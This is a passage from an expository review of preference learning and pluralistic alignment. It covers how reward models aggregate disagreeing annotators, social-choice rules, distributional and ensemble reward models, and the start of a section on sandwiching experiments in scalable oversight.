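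Keeping every label therefore isn't enough to preserve the annotators' perspectives. If the developer pools the labels without identifying who gave them, the minority can affect the scores, but the model still produces a single ranking. Here that ranking is B, A, C, which no annotator gave.

Changing the loss function can change the voting rule. An and colleagues designed losses that imitate other rules, including Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many opponents each one beats, regardless of margin. Copeland's rule would put A first even with every label kept. Choosing a loss function therefore means choosing how to settle disagreements, even when a developer pools labels under the standard loss.

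### Hidden context

The example illustrates a general result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, Bradley–Terry training orders replies by their Borda count across all the hidden contexts.

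One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose including the information reduces the benefit by one unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and increases it by twenty units for each of the other 20%. Including it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per person. Yet 80% of the comparisons favor omitting it, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

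Comparisons don't reveal how much people care. The table gives two sets of hypothetical benefits for the retirement card, both of which fit the same rankings.

| | Benefit to the 60% (A, B, C) | Benefit to the 40% (A, B, C) | Average (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joke hurts those who dislike it | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0, 9.4, 2.0 |
| The joke only mildly disappoints them | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2, 4.6, 3.6 |

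Annotators would make identical choices in both cases, but B is best on average in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always correctly rank options by average benefit from comparisons whose context is hidden. The second case also shows that the Borda count can be wrong about average benefit even when the majority is right about every pair.

Even a little information about who gave each label makes a partial correction possible. Shirali and colleagues derive one that requires only that each comparison be linked to one other comparison by the same annotator, which is another reason to store a code for each annotator.

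Annotators can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on a dataset where they knew the hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both, without being told which labels were which, did so 25% of the time. Removing annotators' mistakes would not solve this problem, because each annotator may have followed their instructions perfectly.

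### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on disagreement in real preference data. They studied MultiPref, the dataset that Jha also used, and HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as divided if annotators favoured different replies, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or saw a tie. They then examined samples of divided pairs by hand. The percentages for the causes of disagreement add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

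| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
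| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small, so each figure could easily be off by several percentage points. Three of the researchers classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6, which is moderate.

The results support the perspectivist view that most disagreement isn't caused by carelessness, but they also suggest that much of it has little to do with values. The most common cause in both datasets is length, which a developer can deal with by letting users ask for shorter answers. Disagreements caused by errors call for a single correct label instead. In one pair, the replies named different algorithms for a number theory problem, and an expert could have checked them. Preserving annotators' separate views is most likely to matter for refusals, and MultiPref contains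 many more of these than HelpSteer2.

### Confident scores for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and tested them on about 500 unseen pairs. The table gives the average probability that the MultiPref models assigned to the reply they scored higher. No annotator rejected the majority's choice on agreed pairs, while on strongly divided pairs each reply had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

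| Training labels | Agreed pairs | All divided pairs | Strongly divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 79% | 80% | 82% |
| All labels | 67% | 66% | 69% |

The reward models were about as decisive on pairs of replies that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on. Training on all the labels made the models less confident on both kinds of pair but no better at distinguishing them. In theory, this training should teach a model smaller reward gaps for divided pairs, but the model has to predict from the text how people will react to a reply it has never seen, and the features that make replies popular, such as more detail, may also divide people.

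LLM judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner for 73% of the pairs annotators agreed on and 74% of the pairs that divided them. It picked a winner for only 43% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie, so it could recognise some ties.

When one reply in a divided pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals in divided pairs, those that suggested a solution beat those that didn't by 74% to 22%, while those that flatly stated an inability to help lost 71% of the time. For ambiguous prompts, a judge gave replies covering several interpretations an average score of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for replies that asked the user what they meant.

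An LLM judge's preferences on divisive prompts can distort comparisons between AI systems. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an LLM judge. On 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. A developer whose policy was to refuse such requests would lose points for following it.

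They recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. That is sensible if the aim is to measure ability, but a developer would then need another test for the removed prompts, which include many of those that test when a model should refuse. Some of these may have a right answer under the developer's policy, and for them a judge that applies the policy would be better than no score.

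### Predicting how far scores spread

One kind of distributional reward model, the mean-variance model, assumes that people's scores for a reply follow a bell curve and predicts the curve's centre and width. Another, the categorical model, predicts the share of people who would give each score on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues trained their mean-variance model on the strength of annotators' preferences. The model gives each reply a curve of possible scores. It treats two replies as tied if their scores differ by less than 0.5, one as slightly better if the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5, and one as significantly better if it is larger. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted share of people giving each answer matches the actual share. A pair counts as probably dividing annotators when its curves are wide compared with the distance between their centres.

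The next table compares the models on how often they agreed with annotators' choices and how well they detected strongly divided pairs. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random strongly divided pair as more divided than a random pair that isn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
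| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the standard and mean-variance models were equally accurate, but only the mean-variance model detected divided pairs better than chance, an advantage that accuracy alone would not reveal. Its detection is still weak: a score of 0.615 means that, given a divided pair and an undivided one, it would rank the wrong one as more divided almost four times in ten. It is therefore better suited to choosing which pairs to send to more annotators than to deciding which ones are divided.

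Siththaranjan and colleagues made a reward model more cautious by scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution instead of the average. With a categorical model, the harmful reply then scored higher on 13% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32%. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness stayed at 66%, slightly below the standard model's 68%. The method effectively scores each reply by its harshest predicted judgment. This is reasonable when the reply is dangerous, but it would also rule out the retirement joke and most other replies that anyone dislikes.

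### Why comparisons cannot reveal the spread

Earlier mean-variance models, including the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, learned only from which reply each annotator chose. Fang and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. If each reply's score has an average r and a standard deviation s, the chance that someone prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

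Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. A 60/40 split requires a ratio of about 0.25, so the averages must be 0.36 apart if both standard deviations are 1, and 3.6 apart if both are 10. Everyone sees the first pair of replies as nearly equal, while the second pair provokes strong and conflicting reactions, but both pairs produce the same 60/40 split. Multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number never changes the predictions.

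Annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier, and comparisons alone can't establish that people disagree more about replies to one prompt than about replies to another. The labels for ties and for slight and significant preferences give the differences between replies a fixed scale. That may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues' model detected divided pairs better than a version trained only on which reply won. That version scored 0.549 on MultiPref.

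Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two "anchors", which record whether a reply is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. The percentages of people who place the reply above each threshold are enough to determine its average and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a reply above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

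In a simulation, the method recovered both the averages and the spreads. In tests with real preference data, it usually made reward models more accurate. For example, a model trained with the method on MultiPref chose the better reply on 82.1% of the items in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares and 73.2% for a mean-variance model without anchors. But on a second test, a version with anchors from a different source scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

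The experiments are weak evidence that anchors capture human disagreement. The preference datasets had no suitable labels, so Fang and colleagues took the anchors from another reward model or from LLM judges. They compared one machine-made score per reply with the two thresholds, but a single score can't show how opinions vary. The anchors also contained information about quality from a strong existing model, which could explain much of the gain in accuracy. A better test would be to ask several people whether each reply is bad, acceptable or good, and check whether the predicted spread matches their answers.

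Another limitation of a bell curve is that it has only one peak. If 60% of people would give the joke 5 and 40% would give it 1, the best-fitting curve peaks at 3.4, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming any particular shape. Its model refines random noise step by step into a possible score, and repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks. Wang and colleagues report that the predicted distributions had more distinct peaks where repeated human ratings showed more disagreement. A categorical model can also represent two peaks, and is simpler. They object that its categories may be too coarse, but this hardly matters when annotators could choose only whole numbers from 1 to 5.

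### Using several reward models

Like a soft label, a predicted spread doesn't show whether the same people dissent each time. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each model a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

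For the retirement card, two weighted models together reproduce all three vote shares, which no single Bradley–Terry model can do. One model ranks the replies A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

An ensemble doesn't need one model per annotator. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble of this kind always exists, and that removing models with extreme views costs little accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be computationally intractable, so they build an approximate one in stages:

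1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares.
2. Calculate the remaining error on each pair.
3. Train another model to predict that error.
4. Add it to the ensemble, adjust all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

Researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were often enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The votes in one dataset, PersonalLLM, came from AI models rather than people.

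The comparison makes the ensembles look better than they are. A model that always sides with the majority predicts a vote of 100% to 0% on every pair. For the retirement card, its average squared error is 0.107. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on all the labels can predict intermediate shares, and its error is only 0.031. Halpern and colleagues count only which reply each model favours because later training tends to amplify whatever a reward model ranks first. But a developer who only wants to predict vote shares should compare an ensemble with a well-trained single model.

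The models in an ensemble also needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among three replies. Half of them might rank the replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes A everyone's second choice. Both populations produce the same pairwise votes, so an ensemble trained on those votes could reproduce either one. Naming one model "the traditionalists" and treating its scores as that group's opinion would therefore be a mistake.

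Asking each annotator to rank all three replies would distinguish the two populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such three-way preferences are needed to learn about unrecorded differences between annotators. Storing annotator IDs would also help, provided the same people judged several of the pairs.

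### When one score is enough

A single score works well when annotators are trying to judge the same thing and differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by average benefit if the variation in people's judgments has the same distribution for every reply and is independent between replies. In practice, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, annotators must understand the question in the same way and have stable views about it, and the rating form must not distort their answers. The researchers think many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one meet these requirements, as do tasks where annotators apply a policy that the developer is entitled to set.

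The assumption of equal variation fails when one reply is bland and another divides people, as happens with many contested items. Even then, a single score may do no harm if the disagreement doesn't affect which reply comes first. If the 40% who dislike teasing had ranked the joke second instead of last, the joke would have won 80% of its comparisons and come first under both majority voting and the Borda count.

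A developer who has kept individual labels can train one reward model on majority labels and another on all the labels, then compare their top-ranked replies on new prompts. Where the top replies differ, the result depends on how the labels are combined, so it is worth adding annotators for that prompt or deciding deliberately whose preferences should count.

This check will miss cases like the Pell Grant, where both models would leave the information out. To find those, the developer has to ask people how much each reply would help or harm them. People can answer with ratings, and a model that learns to predict the ratings by least squares will, with enough data, converge on their average. But people use rating scales differently, and an average still hides who gains and who loses. The developer should therefore also look at the lowest ratings and find out who gave them.

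## Choosing model behaviour when people's preferences differ

Even if labels perfectly record that 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, a developer can't work out from the split alone what the model should do. The model could give the more popular reply every time, alternate between the two, present both, or ask users which kind they want. If the developer doesn't choose, the model will follow the training method's default, which usually favours the majority.

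### How optimisation amplifies a majority

When developers train the main model to earn high rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training maximises:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β is the penalty weight. The model that does best on this objective has a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

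new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A (take the child) to the question about the grandmother's funeral, and 40% prefer reply B (leave her with a friend). A reward model that captures this split gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the trained model will give A 1.5^(1/β) times as often as B. The table shows how often it gives the more popular reply, for this split and for a much closer one.

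| Penalty weight β | People split 60/40 | People split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A penalty weight of 1 reproduces a 60/40 split in preferences, while a weight of 0.1 turns it into about 98/2. The reward model is correct in both cases. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without any penalty, even a 51/49 split would lead the model to give the majority's reply every time. They call this preference collapse.

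The result also depends on the starting model. If the model already gives reply A 80% of the time, training with a weight of 1 raises that to 86%. If it gives A only 20% of the time, the same weight raises that to only 27%, even though most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes each reply's probability proportional to exp(reward) whatever the starting model was. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch between the model's replies and the reward model's preferences by 29% to 41%.

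A model can match the reward model and still not match people's preferences. For the retirement card, a model that matched the rewards learned from all the labels would write the warm note 51% of the time, the joke 38% and the formal message 11%. Yet 60% of the annotators ranked the joke first, and nobody ranked the formal message first.

Amplification is not always a fault. If the funeral model always gives reply A, 60% of parents get the advice they prefer. If it gives A to a random 60% and B to the rest, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Random variation gives the minority their preferred advice 40% of the time instead of never, but 40% of the majority then get advice they don't want. Whether that is an improvement depends on the developer's goal.

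### Three aims for a pluralistic model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims, which most later work has adopted. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective on request, or match how often people in some population give each answer.

The first aim, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about taking a young child to a funeral, a model with this aim would explain why some parents do and others don't. Developers need to know which answers people accept to build such a model, so response sets are more useful than forced choices. Exact vote shares matter less, because a view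 with 15% support may still belong in the reply.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) propose scoring these replies on coverage and validity. Suppose people support four views on a question, and a model presents five views, including three of those four. Its coverage is 75% (three of the four supported views), and its validity is 60% (three of the five presented views). Scoring coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many views as possible, whether or not anyone supported them.

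Presenting a range of answers suits advice, where the user has time to weigh the options, but not a system that must act or give a one-word answer. It can also create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models have difficulty doing this. Leading models also tended to overestimate the number of distinct opinions in a passage when Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested them in *PERSPECTRA*. A model that makes this mistake could phrase one opinion in three ways and present them as three different views.

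Steerable pluralism is the ability to reflect a particular perspective when asked, such as a religious tradition, a school of ethics or a company's policy. It requires labels linked to the people or principles they represent, which a dataset of only majority votes lacks. It suits writing assistants and organisations with their own standards. The main danger is stereotyping. Suppose 60% of a group supports a proposal, and the model supports it 50% of the time by default. If asking for the group's view raises the model's figure to 95%, the model has responded to the request but is now 35 points away from the group's actual level of support instead of 10. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing the steered model's answers with the group's real ones, and including questions on which groups hardly differ.

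Correct outputs can be misleading here too. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models followed organisations' decision policies. In one domain, models had similar output accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the policy. A model that reaches the right decisions for the wrong reasons may depart from the policy in unusual cases.

The third aim, distributional pluralism, requires labels from a representative sample, with enough people per question to estimate how their answers are split. It suits researchers who want to pilot a survey or simulate a population. Standard training seems to work against it. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models from 2024 and earlier with the US public on survey questions. After alignment training, the distance between the model's answers and the public's (0 is a perfect match) rose from 0.37 to 0.53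 for one version of LLaMA 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. Amplification would produce such an increase, but the comparison doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of other parts of training.

A question-answering model that gives each answer as often as the public believes it can repeat the public's mistakes. Suppose 30% of people believe that any tablet is safe to crush. The model would tell this to three users in ten, and some of them would crush a slow-release tablet. Collecting more labels would only make the model match the 30% more precisely. The same objection applies to common but harmful opinions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers before matching it to the public.

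An accurate overall match can also hide errors about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still predicts the overall figure of 50% exactly, but it is wrong by 60 points about each group.

A developer can use one of Halpern and colleagues' reward ensembles for all three aims. After training one model per reward function, the developer can show users every model's reply, let them pick a model, or choose one at random according to the models' weights.

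Research on the aims is uneven. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 stated both an aim and the real population that defined success. Some had more than one aim or population, giving 38 combinations. Of these, 18 concerned matching a distribution, 16 steering and only 4 presenting a range. All four used a general population, so none tested which views the members of a particular country or subgroup considered defensible. Presenting a range, which seems best suited to an ordinary request for advice, therefore has the least evidence behind it. Newer methods may require fewer resources to do this. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier method combined several community-specific models with another that summarised their answers.

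### Sorting the questions first

One way to avoid both false balance and popular errors is to classify a question before deciding how to answer it. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional and whether it is a matter of consensus or pluralism, then apply different tests. On a consensus issue, an answer must hold to the accepted position without excusing misconduct or selecting facts to steer the reader. On a plural issue, it must respect local law and culture, include the main perspectives and avoid pushing one side.

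This is better than applying one standard to everything, because a balanced answer is appropriate only for some questions. But the definition of consensus combines legal foundations, scientific certainty and ethical convention, which justify a single answer in very different ways. A convention shows only what most people in a place accept. If a region's convention condemns a minority, the most contested decision becomes how to label the issue rather than how to answer it, because "regional consensus" would require a model to side with the convention, while "plural" would require it to mention the minority's view.

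Chen and colleagues offer little direct evidence of where real people draw this line. To show that cultures disagree, they had one AI model play people from ten countries and judge 500 samples. Some pairs of these characters agreed less than 70% of the time, but this may partly reflect the model's stereotypes. A developer who adopts the approach should record disagreement about how questions are sorted, and treat a question as plural if qualified people can't agree on which kind it is.

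### Average benefit, the worst-served group and personal replies

For questions that still have more than one valid answer, the developer needs a rule for weighing one person's benefit against another's. Suppose users ask a chatbot how to comfort a bereaved friend, and 80% of them want practical suggestions while 20% want religious ones. The table gives hypothetical benefits on a common scale.

| Reply | Benefit to the 80% | Benefit to the 20% | Average | Lowest |
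|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Religious | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 1 |

Maximising the average selects the practical reply, while protecting the worst-served group selects the mixed one. Personalisation gives the first group the practical reply and the second group the religious one, so everyone gets 9.

There are also rules between the average and the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of them:

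welfare = (average of benefit^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the plain average. As α grows, it gives more weight to whoever benefits least, until it counts only their benefit. At α = 1, where the formula becomes a geometric mean, the practical reply still scores higher than the mixed one, 6.7 to 6. At α = 2, the mixed reply scores higher, 6 to 5.3. The labels don't determine which α the developer should use.

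Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the extreme rule into a training method:

1. Sort annotators into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining the reward models, and repeating.
2. Find the group that the main model currently serves worst.
3. Adjust the main model towards that group's reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

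With one shared reward model, a group's loss provably has a minimum, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population falls. In an experiment where GPT-4 simulated the annotators, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equal groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

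The next table shows how often the trained model beat the starting model according to each group's preferences, across three datasets.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 54–56% | 45–46% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 54–56% | 52–54% |
| MaxMin | 55–58% | 56–60% |

The MaxMin annotators seem to have come equally from both groups, so the last row is more fairly compared with the second row than with the first, where the contrast is striking. Compared with the second row, the second group gains 2 to 8 points. Much of that could be chance, because a win rate measured on only 50 test prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, so this test did not include the method's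 hardest cases, in which one group's gain is another's loss.

Protecting the worst-served group ignores how many people each group contains, a drawback that the small examples don't show. Suppose the mixed reply gives 1% of users a benefit of 3, the other two replies give them no more than that, and a fourth reply gives every user 3.1. A developer following the rule would choose the fourth reply, nearly halving the benefit to 99% of users to give the remaining 1% an extra 0.1. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, since a badly served minority within a group that is well served overall isn't counted separately.

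Personalisation avoids these trade-offs when a reply affects only the person who asked for it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a kind of steerable pluralism, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate topic, because pleasing each user doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can create echo chambers. It also fails when the reply affects someone else. An assistant could learn which users think it acceptable to hide a tablet in a father's dinner and help only them, but the father, who isn't the user, also has an interest in what happens.

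Cases like that call for one public policy for everyone. People who disagree with it lose out, but they can read it, predict what the system will do and argue for a change. One policy is also easier to audit than thousands of personal settings. But it doesn't remove the need to combine preferences. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles, still requires someone to decide who contributes to the list and how to settle their disagreements.

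### Why no calculation can choose the rule

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers are already doing this, often without realising it, and should learn from the field. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
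| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count, which standard reward training imitates, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head results, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the rule discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

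Everyone here agrees on the facts, including what each person prefers, but majority rule still can't settle the choice, because whichever option the developer picks, a majority prefers another. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that the difficulty is general. If a method handles any set of rankings of three or more options, produces a consistent overall ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to the others, then it makes one person a dictator. Every acceptable method therefore fails at least one of these conditions, usually the last.

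The theory can still rule out some bad choices. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with the most first choices. AI models often produce near-identical replies, so a rule that duplicates can distort is poorly suited to training them. Some rules are also easier to manipulate. If three people rate a reply 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, and the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0, but the median would still be 6.

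Several rules pass such tests, and choosing among them is a question of fairness. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so a developer with ratings on a common scale is not bound by it, but must then choose whether to use the average rating, the lowest or something in between. The theory also doesn't determine who should vote, or whether people affected by a reply should count alongside those who asked for it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend separating the description of what people believe from the decision about how a system should act on it. A developer could publish how preferences were split, the rule it applied and its reasons, so that critics can dispute the rule without disputing the data.

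### What different feedback does to a model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much these decisions change a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI replies to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 pairs of prompts and replies, and raters gave different scores in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data.

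One experiment varied how they handled disagreement about toxicity. A more negative number means a larger reduction in toxicity compared with the untrained model.

| Labels used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating per item | −0.229 |
| Majority rating per item | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating per item | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

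Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and that inclusive methods make models safer. The second row casts doubt on this conclusion, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average is a single label that erases individual answers. The benefit seems to come from information about how strongly people object, which an average retains but a majority vote discards. With three raters and five possible scores, many items would have had no majority.

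The versions also differed in size. The first contained 5,475 ratings and the next three at most 1,761 each, while full agreement would have left only about 260 items. The weak result in the last row may therefore be due more to the tiny dataset than to any harm from consensus.

Another experiment compared models trained on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on white raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' feedback. The difference between keeping every rating and majority voting was larger, at 0.084. The choice of training algorithm mattered even more. When used to train for low toxicity and emotional awareness at once, one common algorithm reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by only 0.020.

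The measurements also depend on a single standard, because one AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the replies. Its scores agreed with human experts' in 85% of cases, but the raters disagreed about the qualities it was scoring. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the same replies than white participants did, so a model trained on Black participants' ratings could do well by their standards and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. The experiment shows that feedback from different groups changes a model's behaviour. To find out whom the changes benefit, the researchers would need people from each group to rate the new replies.

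### Is variation worth preserving for its own sake?

Preserving label variation doesn't determine what a model should do, and doesn't always improve it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that the variation is nevertheless valuable in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). The paper says researchers first treated variation as noise to remove, then as a signal that improves performance, and argues for a third stage in which variation becomes a basic principle of design.

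People have a claim to fair consideration that doesn't depend on how useful their answers are as training data. If accuracy were the only reason to keep minority views, a developer could discard them as soon as a benchmark showed no gain. Sorensen and colleagues similarly note that many societies see accepting competing values as a value in itself.

Preserving variation seems to matter as a way of respecting people and their considered views, rather than as an end in itself. Suppose three annotators reject the reply about the hidden tablet, hear the others' reasons and sincerely change their minds. The dataset now contains less variation, but nobody has lost anything. If the three had changed their answers for fear of losing pay, the dataset would look the same, but they would have been treated wrongly. Treating variation as the end could even do harm, by encouraging developers to look for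 differences between groups that mostly agree.

Some tasks also require one decision. A platform can't remove 70% of a post, and removing 70% of similar posts at random would treat the people who wrote them unequally. A pharmacist has to dispense one dose. Xu and colleagues accept this, but propose preserving the disagreement in the reasoning behind the decision. They compare this to a divided court, where the majority's ruling binds everyone but the court also records the dissenting opinions, which makes the judges accountable and gives later courts arguments to draw on.

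The example is a good one, but it supports a more modest claim than theirs. A recorded dissent doesn't change the outcome of the case, but people use it to show that the decision was close, to support an appeal, or to try to persuade a later court to change course. Similarly, a platform could remove a post under its policy, record that three of ten reviewers read it as satire, and give such cases priority on appeal. Dissenting judges explain their reasoning, whereas most annotators only select an option, so a developer who wants a useful record of dissent has to ask annotators for their reasons while they are still available.

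## Oversight experiments scored against one answer key

After a developer decides how a model should behave, people have to check whether it does, which is hard when the model can draw on knowledge they lack. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help these overseers, such as letting them question the model or watch two models debate. To test whether the help works, researchers need a way to tell which of the overseers' judgments were right.

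### Sandwiching

Researchers call the standard design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the overseers and a group of experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test. In Cotra's example, the overseers are people without medical training who try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians review the advice only at the end, to see how well the overseers did.

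The overseers cannot look up the answer, and with a more capable model, nobody may be able to. The clinicians' answers let researchers catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. This works only if those answers deserve more trust than the overseers' do. If clinicians disagree about a piece of advice, an overseer's score depends on which clinician does the marking.

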